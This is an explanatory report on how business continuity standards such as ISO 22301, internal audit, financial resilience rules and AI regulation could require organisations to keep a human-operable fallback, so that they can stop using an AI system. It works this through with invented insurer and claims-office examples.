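# Business continuity standards and audits as a way to keep AI use reversible

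## AI reversibility, business continuity and audit explained

Reversibility, in the use of artificial intelligence (AI), is an organisation's practical ability to withdraw an AI system from a task and still do the task acceptably. An organisation can have this ability when it introduces a system and lose it over the following years, as staff who used to do the work leave, those who stay fall out of practice (deskilling), and nobody updates the written procedures. The system may work well throughout, and the organisation discovers the loss only when it tries to resume the work itself.

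Organisations have long prepared to lose things they depend on, such as buildings, power, computer networks and suppliers. This preparation is usually called business continuity. It now has an international standard, related rules from financial supervisors, and auditors who check it. In principle, all of these could extend to AI by requiring a human-operable fallback, which is an arrangement that lets people deliver a service at a stated minimum level without the AI system or a replacement AI system.

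### Stopping, restoring, replacing and doing without

A manager who says "we could always turn it off" may mean any of four abilities. A hypothetical home insurer, for example, receives 600 claims a day. An AI system reads each claim, checks it against the policy and proposes a payment, and a small team of claims handlers deals with the cases the system refers to them.

The insurer needs someone with the authority and technical means to switch the system off. Doing so prevents further mistakes by the system but also halts claims processing.

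Restoring means getting the same system to run again after a failure. It takes backups, spare computing capacity and a responsive supplier. It doesn't help when an organisation withdraws a system because the system itself is at fault, for example when an insurer finds that its system has underpaid one group of claimants for a year.

Replacing an AI system means switching to another supplier's system. The insurer then needs a second contract, portable data, and time for testing. Replacement satisfies the definition of reversibility for the first system, since the task continues without it. But the insurer depends on AI as much as before, and if both suppliers build on the same underlying model, a flaw in that model affects both.

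An insurer has a human-operable fallback only if its claims handlers can decide claims themselves, without the AI system. This requires enough people who can still judge a claim from the documents, access to the policy records that does not depend on the AI system, usable procedures, and a decision about which claims come first.

Success at one of these is poor evidence of success at another. If an insurer restores its AI system within two hours in every drill, the drills don't show whether its claims handlers could work without it. Reliable restoration may even make the handlers less able to do so, because they never get any practice.

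### The worry about gradual disempowerment

Much of the interest in reversibility comes from an argument about society. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they depended on people's work and thought, and that AI weakens this dependence. Firms under competitive pressure hand decisions to AI, and those that insist on close human oversight fall behind. Once a task seems likely to be automated, firms and workers also stop investing in the skill, which the paper calls "anticipatory disinvestment", and the lack of skill makes the handover more likely. All this can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent it. They think the result could be a permanent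 loss of human influence, and possibly extinction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms in this scenario and a similar one and finds omissions. The argument also rests on reasoning about incentives rather than on measurement. But a single organisation can lose skills in the way the paper describes, whether or not the conclusion about humanity is right.

### How a requirement becomes a certificate

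A management system is what an organisation uses to set aims and make sure it meets them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes standards for such systems in quality, information security and many other fields. Its standard for business continuity is ISO 22301, *Security and resilience — Business continuity management systems — Requirements* (2019). It lists the components of a management system as a policy, competent people with defined responsibilities, supporting documents, and processes for planning, operating, assessing and improving. The standard sets requirements for the management system but does not specify how fast a hospital or a bank must recover.

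In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* separates management system standards that contain requirements (Type A) from those that offer only guidance (Type B), and organisations can be certified only against Type A. ISO 22301 is Type A, and its companion volume of guidance is Type B. An auditor therefore could not enforce advice about AI fallbacks in the companion volume.

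Suppose a Type A standard did require an organisation to be able to perform the task without its AI system, at a minimum level set by the organisation. ISO defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far the organisation fulfils the criteria. The auditor of the invented insurer would therefore start by collecting records of a rehearsal and the rota of handlers on call, and by interviewing some of those handlers. If half the people on the rota had never decided a claim unaided, the auditor would record a nonconformity, which is a requirement that the organisation does not fulfil. The insurer would then train those handlers and take what ISO calls "corrective action", which means removing the cause of the nonconformity, perhaps an induction course that dropped manual assessment when the AI system arrived.

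The auditor may come from the organisation itself (a first-party audit), from a customer (second-party) or from an independent body (third-party). Only a third-party audit can lead to a certificate. ISO plays no part in certification and explains that outside firms, known as certification bodies, do the audits and issue the certificates. An organisation may also declare its own conformity without certification.

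TÜV NORD's *Description of the certification process* (2026) shows what a certification body does in practice. It covers quality, environmental and other management systems and does not list ISO 22301, but the procedure follows a general pattern. In stage 1, the auditors review the client's documents and judge whether the client is ready. In stage 2, they use interviews, checks of information and audits of particular processes to evaluate whether the client has implemented the system and whether it works. The client has six weeks from the last day of the audit to submit a cause analysis and action plan for each nonconformity. If the client does not close the nonconformities in time, TÜV NORD issues no certificate, or withdraws an existing one. A certificate runs for three years, with a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year until the full recertification audit.

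*ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, an explainer by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes how an accreditation body checks that certification bodies are competent and impartial. Accreditation is not compulsory, so a certificate for the same standard can come from an accredited or an unaccredited body.

According to BSI's *conformity assessment requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems*, a summary by the British national standards body, a certificate demonstrates that the management system conforms to the requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and is effectively implemented. The organisation sets these objectives itself. If the insurer's stated objective is to have its AI system running again within a day, an accurate certificate can confirm that it can do this without including any information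 about the handlers.

### Continuity, resilience and internal audit

ISO defines business continuity as an organisation's capability to continue delivering products and services during a disruption, within acceptable time frames and at a predefined capacity. A business continuity plan is documented information that guides the response. Paper compliance means having the plan without the capability. The policies, analyses, plans, exercises and reviews together make up a business continuity management system (BCMS). The current edition of ISO 22301 dates from 2019. A third edition is in committee draft, and the comment period has closed.

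Supervisors, mainly in finance, use the term "operational resilience". The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors agree on common standards, describes it in *Operational resilience* (2026) as a bank's ability to deliver critical operations through disruption, and tells banks to assume that disruptions will occur. Banks that assume this put less effort into estimating how likely a failure is and more into planning what they would do after one. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms to identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the maximum disruption they may allow. Firms in scope had until 31 March 2025 to ensure they could operate within those tolerances.

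Organisations can choose whether to adopt ISO 22301, although in some industries a law or contract makes certification compulsory. The worst a certification body can do is withhold or withdraw the certificate. UK banks and insurers, however, fall under the FCA's rules because of the business they are in. Under ISO 22301, an organisation measures itself against its own continuity needs and obligations. A firm under the FCA's rules also sets its own tolerances, but it must consider harm to consumers and markets, which it might otherwise leave others to bear. The Basel guidelines are less binding than the UK rules because they elaborate on the Basel Committee's standards and national supervisors apply them.

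Internal audit is a function inside an organisation, independent of its management, that reports to the board on whether controls work. It does not issue certificates, and the board decides how far to act on its findings. The *Organizational Resilience Topical Requirement*, published in April 2026 by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, sets a minimum baseline for auditing resilience. Auditors who give assurance on resilience must assess, among other things, whether the organisation periodically checks the competence of people in critical roles and whether it tests its plans. The document also distinguishes a business continuity plan, which sets out how to maintain critical functions and return to normal, from a disaster recovery plan, which sets out how to restore IT systems and data. A disaster recovery plan therefore covers restoring an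 AI system, but any arrangements for working without it have to be in the business continuity plan.

### The business impact analysis and its measures

Continuity planning starts with the business impact analysis (BIA), a study of how the harm from a disruption grows over time. *Security and resilience — Business continuity management systems — Guidelines for business impact analysis*, a summary of ISO guidance by the standards seller iTeh Standards, describes a process in which the analyst identifies the most important activities, sets times for resuming them, identifies their resources and dependencies, obtains management's approval and reviews the result periodically.

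This work produces three measures, which the glossary in the University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* defines in ISO's terms. The maximum tolerable period of disruption (MTPD) is the time it would take for the harm from a stopped activity to become unacceptable. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the time, within the MTPD, for resuming the activity at a specified minimum capacity. The minimum business continuity objective (MBCO) is the lowest level of service the organisation can accept during the disruption.

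At the invented insurer, a day without decisions on claims annoys customers. By the third day, families with flooded homes have no money for somewhere to stay, and management judges any further delay unacceptable, so the MTPD is three days. To leave a margin, management sets an RTO of one day. Of the 600 claims that arrive daily, 120 are urgent. The MBCO is to decide those on the day they arrive, while the other 480 wait.

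Suppose the AI system now fails. If technicians restore it in six hours, the insurer meets all its targets. If the insurer has to work without it, the 120 urgent claims each day need 15 handlers, because a handler working unaided decides eight a day. The insurer has kept only nine handlers, who can decide 72 claims, so 48 families a day go without an answer, from the first day to the thirtieth. The analysis and the targets are the same in both cases, so whether the insurer passes depends entirely on whether its planners took recovery to mean restoring the system or working without it.

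A second difficulty in the example is that, even with all 15 handlers, the queue grows by 480 claims each working day and reaches 9,600 after 20 days. Continuity measures were designed for interruptions, but a decision to stop using an AI system may have no end date. A minimum that management can accept for a few days may be unacceptable for a withdrawal that lasts months.

### Why existing instruments look promising

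Business continuity work already has the inspectors, money and senior oversight that a new regime for AI reversibility would need. Certification bodies visit their clients every year. The IIA expects internal auditors to assess whether the organisation budgets for the people, technology and funds it would need in a crisis, and whether test results reach the board. The Basel Committee wants a bank's board to review and approve its approach to resilience. Many of ISO's management standards, including the one for AI management systems, share a common structure, so an organisation can run AI management and business continuity as a single system. Adding a reversibility requirement to these arrangements should cost much less than building a separate regime.

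Before that hope is justified, someone has to show that continuity standards and audits can cover an organisation's ability to stop using AI. ISO defines a disruption as an incident that causes an unplanned shortfall in expected delivery. A breakdown of the AI system easily fits that definition, but a board's decision to withdraw a system it no longer trusts fits much less well, because the board planned the withdrawal. Continuity plans also aim to restore normal operations, and once an AI system has done a job for some years, normal operations include using it.

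Hiring the six handlers the insurer lacks would also add six salaries a year for a fallback it might never use. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition squeezes this kind of spending, and an audit does not by itself remove that pressure. A rule that binds every insurer would at least make competitors bear the same cost, which they could avoid under a voluntary standard.

Auditors' evidence must also reflect what people can actually do, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. "A plan on file is evidence of intent," writes Richard Chambers, a former head of the IIA, who argues that only testing gives evidence of capability. His article, *What the new Organisational Resilience Topical Requirement means for internal audit*, cites a 2026 survey of more than 500 people in audit, risk, continuity and related fields. Of the leaders surveyed, 92% were confident that their organisation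 could meet its recovery objectives, but only 39% had met their recovery times in their most significant disruption. The article is sponsored content, and the survey comes from Optro, which sells software for this kind of work and benefits from alarming results. An organisation's worst disruption is also a harsh test of its usual performance. Still, 54% had overrun their recovery window at some point in the past year, which is hard to reconcile with near-universal confidence. The figures cover recovery in general, and an organisation that restores its systems on time may still lack the people to work without them.

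## How ISO 22301 works and where an AI requirement would fit

The invented insurer could hold a valid ISO 22301 certificate with too few handlers to work without its AI system, because the standard's wording is strict about some steps and loose about others. BSI's *Security and resilience* (2019), the British edition, reproduces the international text without changes. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Nearly everything specific to business continuity is in clause 8, and much of the rest is wording shared with ISO's other management system standards.

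The output of each step generally feeds the next, though an organisation may do the risk assessment before the impact analysis if it prefers.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (clause 4) | Internal and external issues, laws, needs of customers and other interested parties | A document naming the parts of the organisation and the products in scope, with reasons for exclusions |
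| Policy and objectives (5 and 6) | Top management's direction, applicable requirements | A continuity policy and objectives |
| Impact analysis (8.2.2) | Activities behind each product, criteria for harm | Time limits, minimum capacities, priorities, resources and dependencies |
| Risk assessment (8.2.3) | Priority activities and their resources | A decision on which risks need treatment |
| Strategies and resources (8.3) | Both analyses, costs, willingness to take risk | Chosen solutions and the resources for them |
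| Plans (8.4) | Chosen solutions | Response teams, thresholds for action, procedures |
| Exercises (8.5) | Plans, objectives, scenarios | Reports with outcomes and improvements |
| Evaluation (8.6) | Exercise and incident reports, suppliers' capabilities | A judgement on the analyses and plans, and updates to them |
| Internal audit (9.2) | The standard, the organisation's own requirements, evidence | Findings for the relevant managers |
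| Management review (9.3) | Audit results, changes, lessons from disruptions | Decisions on scope, analyses, plans and controls |

### Scope and objectives

Suppose the invented insurer brought in its AI system three years ago and now works through these steps. It decides which parts of the business its continuity system will include. It must explain any exclusion, and no exclusion may affect its ability or responsibility to provide the continuity that its analyses or the law require. But the insurer does those analyses itself, so if it concludes that claims decisions can wait two weeks, it can defend leaving them out.

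When an outside company performs part of an organisation's function, ISO 22301 keeps that function within the organisation's management system, even though the company itself is outside it. The same applies when the organisation buys an AI system from a supplier, so an insurer remains answerable for the continuity of claims decisions even if it uses a software firm's model to propose every payment.

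The insurer then sets its continuity objectives, which must be consistent with its policy, be measurable if practicable, and take applicable requirements into account. "Decide 120 urgent claims a day with no AI system in use" and "restore the claims system within a day" would both meet those conditions, and nothing in the standard favours one over the other.

### What the impact analysis records

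In the insurer's impact analysis, the activity is deciding urgent claims, and the AI system is only one of the resources it uses. So on a careful reading, the recovery time objective applies to the claims decision, not the software.

It is easy to confuse planning to restore an AI system with planning to continue the work without it, and guidance on technology adds to the confusion. BSI's *Information and communication technology readiness for business continuity* (2025) summarises a separate international guideline, ISO/IEC 27031, on preparing technology to support essential functions through a disruption. It covers recovery times, continuity plans and testing, all as they apply to the technology. An insurer that asks its IT department to do the continuity planning for its AI system will probably get a plan for restoring that system.

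A subtler problem arises when the insurer lists its resources, which under the standard include people and skills as well as technology. Before automation, the analysis of claims decisions would have listed 75 handlers, the number needed for 600 claims a day at eight each. Today it lists the model, its data, its supplier and nine handlers for the cases the model refers. The new list is correct, because the analysis records what the activity needs as it now runs, and that no longer includes the other handlers. To keep a record of them, the insurer would have to draw up a second list of what the activity would need if people did it, and the standard does not require one.

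The insurer must review the analysis at planned intervals and whenever there are significant changes in the organisation or its surroundings. Bringing in an AI system to propose payments surely counts as significant. But at that point the handlers are still employed and in practice, so a review would find no problem with the fallback. Their skills fade over the next three years without any single change that would trigger another review. Only a planned review can catch this, and the standard lets the organisation decide how often to hold one.

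The insurer adds to its risk assessment the ways it might lose the AI system: an outage, a supplier's bankruptcy, a regulator's order, or the discovery that the system has been wrong for months. It then decides which risks require treatment. It may rate a long withdrawal as unlikely and accept the risk.

### Proposals for adding AI to the analysis

Some continuity practitioners want to change the impact analysis itself. Saúl Varela, a consultant to banks and insurers, sets out one version in Risk and Resilience Hub's *What Your BIA Misses When AI Is in the Critical Path* (2026). Varela's starting point is that an AI system can be fully available and still produce wrong results, with no alarm to mark the failure. The article proposes five additional questions for any process that depends on AI:

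- How would the organisation know if the outputs had been incorrect for 24 hours?
- What is the manual alternative if it must suspend the system?
- Who has the authority to suspend it in an emergency?
- What checks would confirm that the system is reliable after restoration?
- If the system made a consequential decision on its own, could the organisation reconstruct why, and on what authority?

Varela would also have planners record what the AI system needs to behave as expected, including the model version, the data it draws on and the prompts. A change in any of these can alter the system's decisions without stopping it. Varela's most useful observation is that manual fallback procedures generally assume the previous system's outputs were accurate. If the insurer's model has misread policies for ten working days before anyone notices, the handlers inherit 6,000 doubtful decisions along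 with the day's new claims, so a fallback sized only for new claims would be too small.

Varela goes too far in calling the recovery time objective "meaningless" for AI. The objective still works when planners attach it to the activity, as ISO 22301 does, because the activity has resumed when the insurer is again deciding claims to an acceptable standard, by whatever means. It loses its meaning if they attach it to the software, which can be running but unfit for use. The question about a manual alternative is also less informative than it appears, because a manager can answer "handlers revert to manual assessment" in good faith without knowing how many handlers could do it.

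The Business Continuity Institute, a professional body, published *When AI Fails, Everything Fails Differently* (Wasim, 2025), which proposes an "AI System Impact Analysis" alongside the usual impact analysis. It would add two targets. A recovery accuracy objective would set the minimum acceptable performance of the model after recovery, and a recovery fairness objective would require that a fallback, manual or otherwise, not bring back biases the AI system was meant to remove. The article gives the example of a fraud detection system that fails over to simple rules within hours. The service is running, but 70% of the payments it flags as fraudulent are legitimate.

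Minimum levels of service usually concern volume, so a minimum for quality would add to them. But setting it too high could rule out the human fallback. If the model is more accurate than the handlers, an accuracy target set at the model's normal level would leave a second AI system as the only acceptable recovery. The minimum has to be what customers can tolerate during a disruption, which may be well below what they normally get.

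Both are opinion pieces by consultants in this field, and neither reports a trial of its method. The consultants agree, though, that the usual questionnaire is poorly suited to a system that fails while running.

### Strategies, resources and plans

After finishing its analyses, the insurer chooses how it would keep going. The standard requires it to judge the options by how well they meet the time limits and capacities, protect the activity, and make disruption less likely, shorten it or limit its effects. The choice also takes into account costs, benefits and how much risk the organisation will accept. A standby copy of the AI system does well on nearly all of these criteria, whereas extra handlers cost money every month and don't make an outage less likely.

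The insurer must then work out what resources its chosen solutions need, considering at least people, data, IT systems and suppliers. This is the closest the standard comes to a requirement about people at this stage. But if the solution is a standby system, the people to consider are the technicians it needs.

Once an organisation has chosen a human fallback, however, it must implement and maintain that fallback so that it can be activated when needed. Each response team must have named members and alternates who are competent to do their part. The plans must contain procedures for delivering the service at the agreed capacity, and each plan must be "usable and available at the time and place at which it is required". An auditor who found that the insurer had chosen manual assessment but had only nine of the 15 handlers it needed would have firm grounds for a nonconformity.

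AI changes the content of the plans as well. A plan has to include a threshold for activating the response, which is harder to set for a system whose decisions look odd than for one that has crashed. Somebody needs the authority to suspend a system that is still running. If the insurer normally searches its documents through an AI assistant, staff must be able to find the procedures when that assistant is also down.

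The general clause on competence is looser. It requires people whose work affects continuity to be competent on the basis of "appropriate education, training, or experience", and the organisation must keep evidence of their competence. There is no rule about how recent the experience must be. If a claims handler last decided claims by hand three years ago, an auditor who wanted proof of recent practice would have to argue that this experience is no longer appropriate.

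### Exercises, evaluation and review

The standard requires a programme of exercises and tests that, taken together over time, validates the organisation's strategies and solutions. The exercises must use appropriate scenarios, develop the competence of people with a role in a disruption, and end in a report with actions for improvement, which the organisation must carry out. Exercises must take place at "planned intervals" and when there are significant changes, but the standard sets no minimum frequency and does not require any exercise to be live.

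AI adds scenarios that most programmes lack. Scopelliti's *What Happens When AI Becomes Part of the Crisis?* suggests two. In the first, the AI system is unavailable. In the second, which Scopelliti considers harder, it is available, authorised and operating, but wrong. An exercise could measure what Scopelliti calls the "Detection Gap", the time between an AI system crossing an authorised boundary and people recognising that it has. Wasim reports that some organisations degrade a model every month to see whether staff notice before customers or regulators do, but doesn't name any of them.

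Scopelliti also proposes a test of five capabilities: detecting that an AI agent is behaving abnormally, isolating it, revoking its permissions, continuing without it, and reconstructing what it did. The test is for an agent that manages incidents, so continuing without it means that people can still run the emergency response. An insurer could pass that part of the test because its IT staff can manage a crisis by hand, even if its claims handlers cannot decide a claim by hand. The same test would cover ordinary work if the insurer applied it to the claims system.

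After exercises, the insurer must evaluate whether its analyses, solutions and plans are adequate, and whether relevant suppliers have adequate continuity capabilities. For an AI supplier, that would naturally mean looking at its record of outages and its backup arrangements, but the insurer would learn nothing about the handlers from even the best possible result.

The organisation also decides what to monitor and measure. The insurer could count how many claims each handler decides unaided in a month, and would see the skill fading long before any exercise revealed it. Its internal auditors then check whether the insurer has implemented and maintained the continuity system effectively. They also check whether the system conforms to the standard and to the insurer's own requirements, so they must check any rule the insurer has written for itself.

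Top management reviews the whole system at planned intervals. The review must cover changes in internal issues that matter to continuity, and risks that earlier assessments did not adequately address. A board could discuss the loss of manual skills here. The review may also change the system's scope, so a board could respond to an inconvenient finding about claims by removing claims from the scope, subject to the limits on exclusions.

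### Conforming without a fallback

The insurer can pass its audit even if it keeps no one who can decide a claim without the AI. It includes claims decisions in the scope and sets an objective of resuming them within a day. Its impact analysis lists the AI system as a critical resource. It chooses a standby system at another site and a contract with a second AI supplier as its solution. Technicians write the plan and run an exercise twice a year, restoring claims processing in six hours. The auditors see good records of all this and find no nonconformity.

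ISO 22301's definition of a disruption gives little reason to think that an organisation must deal with the loss of skill itself, because delivery does not fall short while the AI system works. A disruption must also be an incident, which the standard defines as an event, and a three-year decline in skill is hardly an event.

Clause 8.1 is more promising, because it requires an organisation to "review the consequences of unintended changes" and mitigate adverse effects. Handlers' fading skill is clearly an unintended change, but the clause covers only the processes an organisation needs to meet the standard's other requirements. If the insurer has chosen manual assessment as a solution, the clause applies, because handlers who can no longer do it put that solution at risk. The clause does not help if the insurer has chosen a standby AI system, since the handlers' skills are then not part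 of any process covered by the standard.

Whether the standard keeps AI use reversible therefore depends almost entirely on which solutions an organisation chooses under clause 8.3. Nothing before that choice stops the organisation from relying wholly on AI. Once it has chosen a solution, it has fairly strong duties to maintain, staff, exercise and evaluate it. A new requirement would need to apply to the choice, or to the impact analysis that informs it, and could leave most of the later clauses unchanged.

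There is a reasonable case for letting organisations choose their own fallbacks, as ISO 22301 does now. The standard is written for organisations of every type and size, and it does not require a paper fallback for telephones or databases. For some tasks a human fallback would be absurd. A large card network could not afford enough people to screen its payments for fraud as they happen, so a second automated system is the sensible protection. Any requirement for human fallbacks has to allow for such cases, which makes it harder to write and easier to evade.

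### The third edition

The standard is being revised. *ISO/TC292 規格開発状況資料* (2026), a status list from the Japanese Standards Association, reports that the national bodies approved a revision in a ballot that ran from September to November 2025. According to ISO's record for *Security and resilience*, the committee draft went out on 13 March 2026 and the comment period closed on 10 May. As of June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed no later stage.

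The draft's published scope, which ISO carried over word for word from the 2019 edition, does not mention AI. This is weak evidence about whether the rest of the draft does, because the scope names no technology. Outsiders cannot check the full text, because committee drafts circulate within the technical committee.

Additions are still possible after the committee stage, when a text becomes a draft International Standard and needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote (ISO, 2026). Member bodies then hold a confirmation vote on the final draft, on the same terms. National bodies may consult the public on a draft International Standard, as BSI did in early 2026 with ISO 22316, a related guideline on organisational resilience. Someone could propose an AI fallback during such a consultation, though this would mean changing a text that committee members had already negotiated.

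The previous revision gives reason to be cautious about expecting an AI requirement in the next one. The foreword to ISO's *Security and resilience* (2019) reports that the second edition clarified the requirements of the first and added none. BSI's *Business continuity management standard ISO 22301 revision* mentions that users had asked for less prescriptive procedures. Requiring organisations to keep people able to do particular work would go against that preference.

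The revision of ISO 22313, the companion guidance, is at an earlier stage. The current version is ISO's *Security and resilience* (2020). DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the revision to 28 April 2026 in its *Security and resilience* listing. By June the committee had approved the project and begun drafting, according to the entry in ISO's *Security and resilience* series. The published summary of the new edition does not mention AI either.

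### Requirement, guidance or amendment

A requirement in the third edition would have the most force, since every certified organisation would have to meet it and every certification auditor would have to check it. It would also be the hardest to get, because it needs wide agreement among national bodies, must make sense for a small charity as well as a bank, and there is little time to add it. Seven years separated the first two editions, so if the third appears without such a clause, the next full revision could be another seven years away.

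Guidance is easier to place than a requirement, and several documents could include it. One is ISO 22313. Another is ISO 22331, the advice on choosing strategies and solutions, which the committee is turning into a full standard. That draft has also been through a comment period, according to its entry in ISO's *Security and resilience* series, and it covers the choice on which the insurer's fallback depends. Varela's questions seem to fit best in the guidelines for impact analysis, but JSA lists those as confirmed without revision in 2025. ISO/TS 22330, a guideline on the people aspects of continuity, was under review until March 2026.

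Resilience First (2026), a business network, says the draft of ISO 22316 includes indicators, thresholds and stress tests, and covers the workforce. The draft shows that the committee will consider measuring capability. But ISO 22316 is also a guideline, so an organisation can ignore it and keep its ISO 22301 certificate.

Guidance can still affect audits indirectly. Clause 8.6 requires an organisation to evaluate its compliance with the law, its own policy and "industry best practices". If ISO's guidance recommended a manual fallback for critical AI and the industry adopted it, an auditor could ask whether the insurer had evaluated itself against that practice. The insurer would have to answer, but it might still decline to follow the practice.

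A short amendment would be quicker than either. In February 2024, following a decision by its Technical Management Board, ISO added the same climate change amendment to ISO 22301 and other management system standards. According to JSA, one new sentence reads "The organization shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue", and a note adds that interested parties can have requirements related to climate change.

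An AI version might oblige organisations to determine whether dependence on AI is a relevant issue. It would reach every certified organisation at once and raise the subject with managers who had never considered it. But it would require only that determination, so the insurer could record that AI is relevant and go on relying on its standby system. The climate sentence sits in clause 4.1, and the issues an organisation identifies there bear on the scope and effectiveness of the management system. The standard deals with risks of disruption separately, in clause 8.2. An amendment to the impact analysis would have more effect, but ISO could no longer add the same sentence to all its management standards.

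Legislators and large customers could also act without waiting for ISO. The 2019 text already requires an organisation to identify and take into account the legal requirements that apply to the continuity of its services, and to determine what its relevant interested parties require. If a law or contract obliged the insurer to keep a human fallback for claims, that obligation would become part of its continuity system and its audits.

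Of these routes, guidance in ISO 22313 and ISO 22331 is the most realistic in the near term, and a requirement in clause 8 is the one that would change the insurer's behaviour. The two could support each other, since committees find it easier to require something organisations have already tried. An amendment modelled on the climate amendment would do little on its own.

### Standards and law on AI itself

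Rules about AI could include a reversibility requirement. Several of them give people the power to intervene in AI systems, and some go further than others.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the management system standard for organisations that develop or use AI. It is voluntary, and organisations can be certified against it. It requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems, including possible consequences for individuals and society, and to select controls from an annex or justify leaving them out. Under one control, the organisation documents the human resources and competences it uses to develop, deploy, operate and retire its AI systems. A firm can have all the skills to run an AI system without having anyone who can do the work the system does. An organisation may choose a human fallback to treat a risk, but the standard doesn't require one.

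Varela's article for Risk and Resilience Hub similarly argues that ISO/IEC 42001 governs how an organisation manages its AI but does not cover what to do when a system it depends on degrades or fails. Wasim recommends running ISO 22301 and ISO/IEC 42001 together. This would at least bring together the people who understand the model and the people who write the continuity plans, but it would not add a requirement that is missing from both standards.

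ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from 2024, is about controllability, the ability of a human or another external agent to intervene in an AI system's functioning. It covers observing the system's state, changing it, and transferring control, including the resources a transfer takes and how the system should handle uncertainty during one. Transferring control comes close to reversibility because it requires a recipient, but that recipient may be another machine. The specification also deals with the design of the system, so a haulage company could buy trucks with an excellent handover procedure and still employ nobody fit to drive them.

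The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, and its Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, decide not to use it in a particular situation, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

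Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Parliament and Council both backed those as fixed dates in their negotiating positions in spring 2026. A deployer should check the consolidated text for the date that applies to it. The articles also cover fewer systems than a continuity standard would. Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not handling home insurance claims, so the articles probably wouldn't cover the invented insurer's system.

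Article 14 comes closest to requiring a fallback when it lets an overseer decide not to use the system in a particular situation. That presupposes someone who can handle that case another way, but the article does not require enough people to handle every case without the system, day after day. For example, a competent overseer of an AI system that ranks loan applications may be able to spot a bad ranking but be unable to assess a thousand applications alone.

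If a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 requires it to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A lender could therefore be legally required to switch off its credit scoring system at short notice, but the article doesn't require it to have anyone ready to assess the loans.

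## What people need to take over from an AI system

A human-operable fallback has six parts: enough people, current skill, access to data and tools that do not run through the AI system, written procedures, authority to switch over, and a way to reconcile the records afterwards. An organisation can lack any one of these even if it has the other five. For example, a lender that must stop using its credit scoring system tomorrow needs enough employees who are free to assess loans by hand and still good at it. They need the applicants' records, instructions that match the loans the lender sells now, and someone with the authority to tell them to start. Later, somebody has to reconcile their decisions with the lender's records.

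### How each part fails

Headcount is the easiest part to check, but it is also easy to overstate. The home insurer's nine handlers are already busy with referred claims, which are difficult, take longer than most, and keep arriving during an outage. Some of the nine will be on holiday. If the complaints department's plan relies on borrowing the same people, the insurer can't carry out both plans, even though each looks sound on its own.

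A handler who is out of practice may still decide claims correctly but take twice as long, which immediately creates a queue. Another may work at the usual pace but miss an exclusion in the policy, an error the insurer discovers months later through complaints, or never. Staff who joined after automation may have only checked the system's proposals, so they have no earlier skill to recover.

Handlers also need to be able to read the case documents without the AI system. Suppose the system summarises each claim, and the insurer has let the licences for its old document viewer lapse because nobody used it. If the insurer then switches the system off, handlers cannot open the documents, even though they still exist. The surest way to find such dependencies is to disconnect the system for an hour and see which screens stop working.

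Written procedures go out of date when products change. A manual from 2023 does not cover a policy that the insurer launched in 2025 and that only the AI system has ever assessed. Other rules may be missing because a manager changed a threshold in the system's settings without recording it. Staff who follow the old manual will then make wrong decisions without realizing it.

A manager without clear authority to suspend an AI system has good reason to wait for more evidence, because the downsides of suspending a system that is still running are immediate and obvious, while those of leaving it on are uncertain. At the home insurer, each day of waiting adds 600 doubtful decisions. In the article for Risk and Resilience Hub, Varela recommends that every critical process that depends on AI have a named owner, who answers for what the system may do, how staff monitor it and who may suspend it.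 Otherwise the supplier, the IT department and the business can each hold another responsible.

Planners are most likely to forget reconciliation, because a plan tends to end when the system comes back. If handlers recorded their decisions in a spreadsheet and nobody transfers them, the restored system may pay the same claims again. The insurer also has to decide how far back to recheck the system's own work. Varela suggests documenting the last state in which the organisation trusted the system. Without that record, the insurer has no good way to choose a starting date.

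The scarcest resource limits how much work people can take over. An office with 40 trained staff but only 25 working log-ins can do the work of only 25 people, and training ten more won't increase that.

### How much work people can take over

Take a second invented organisation, a claims office that receives 2,000 cases a day, nearly all of which an AI system decides. Its MBCO is 60% of normal volume, or 1,200 cases a day. It has 40 staff who can each decide 20 cases a day without the system, which makes 800. Two formulas give the consequences of losing the system:

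Backlog = (arrivals − manual output) × days without the system

Clearing time = backlog ÷ spare capacity after restoration

After ten days the backlog is (2,000 − 800) × 10, or 12,000 cases. Once the system is back, the office can handle 2,500 cases a day, but 2,000 new ones arrive each day, so it clears the backlog at 500 a day, which takes 24 days.

If lost practice cuts output from 20 cases a day per person to 15, the same 40 staff decide 600 a day. The backlog reaches 14,000 and takes 28 days to clear. The effect on the MBCO is much larger. To decide 1,200 cases a day, the office needs 60 staff at 20 cases each and 80 at 15. It has 40, so losing a quarter of each person's output doubles the shortage from 20 people to 40.

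| Situation | Cases decided per day | Backlog after ten days | Days to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manual fallback | 0 | 20,000 | 40 |
| 40 staff, out of practice | 600 | 14,000 | 28 |
| 40 staff, in practice | 800 | 12,000 | 24 |
| Enough staff to meet the MBCO | 1,200 | 8,000 | 16 |

An office that meets its minimum business continuity objective (MBCO) every day can still need 16 days to catch up, so a planner has to calculate waiting times separately. If staff take cases in order of arrival, the longest wait is the backlog divided by daily arrivals, which is six days for the practised staff and seven for the others. The office can compare these waits with its maximum tolerable period of disruption (MTPD). If staff take urgent cases first, the other cases wait longer.

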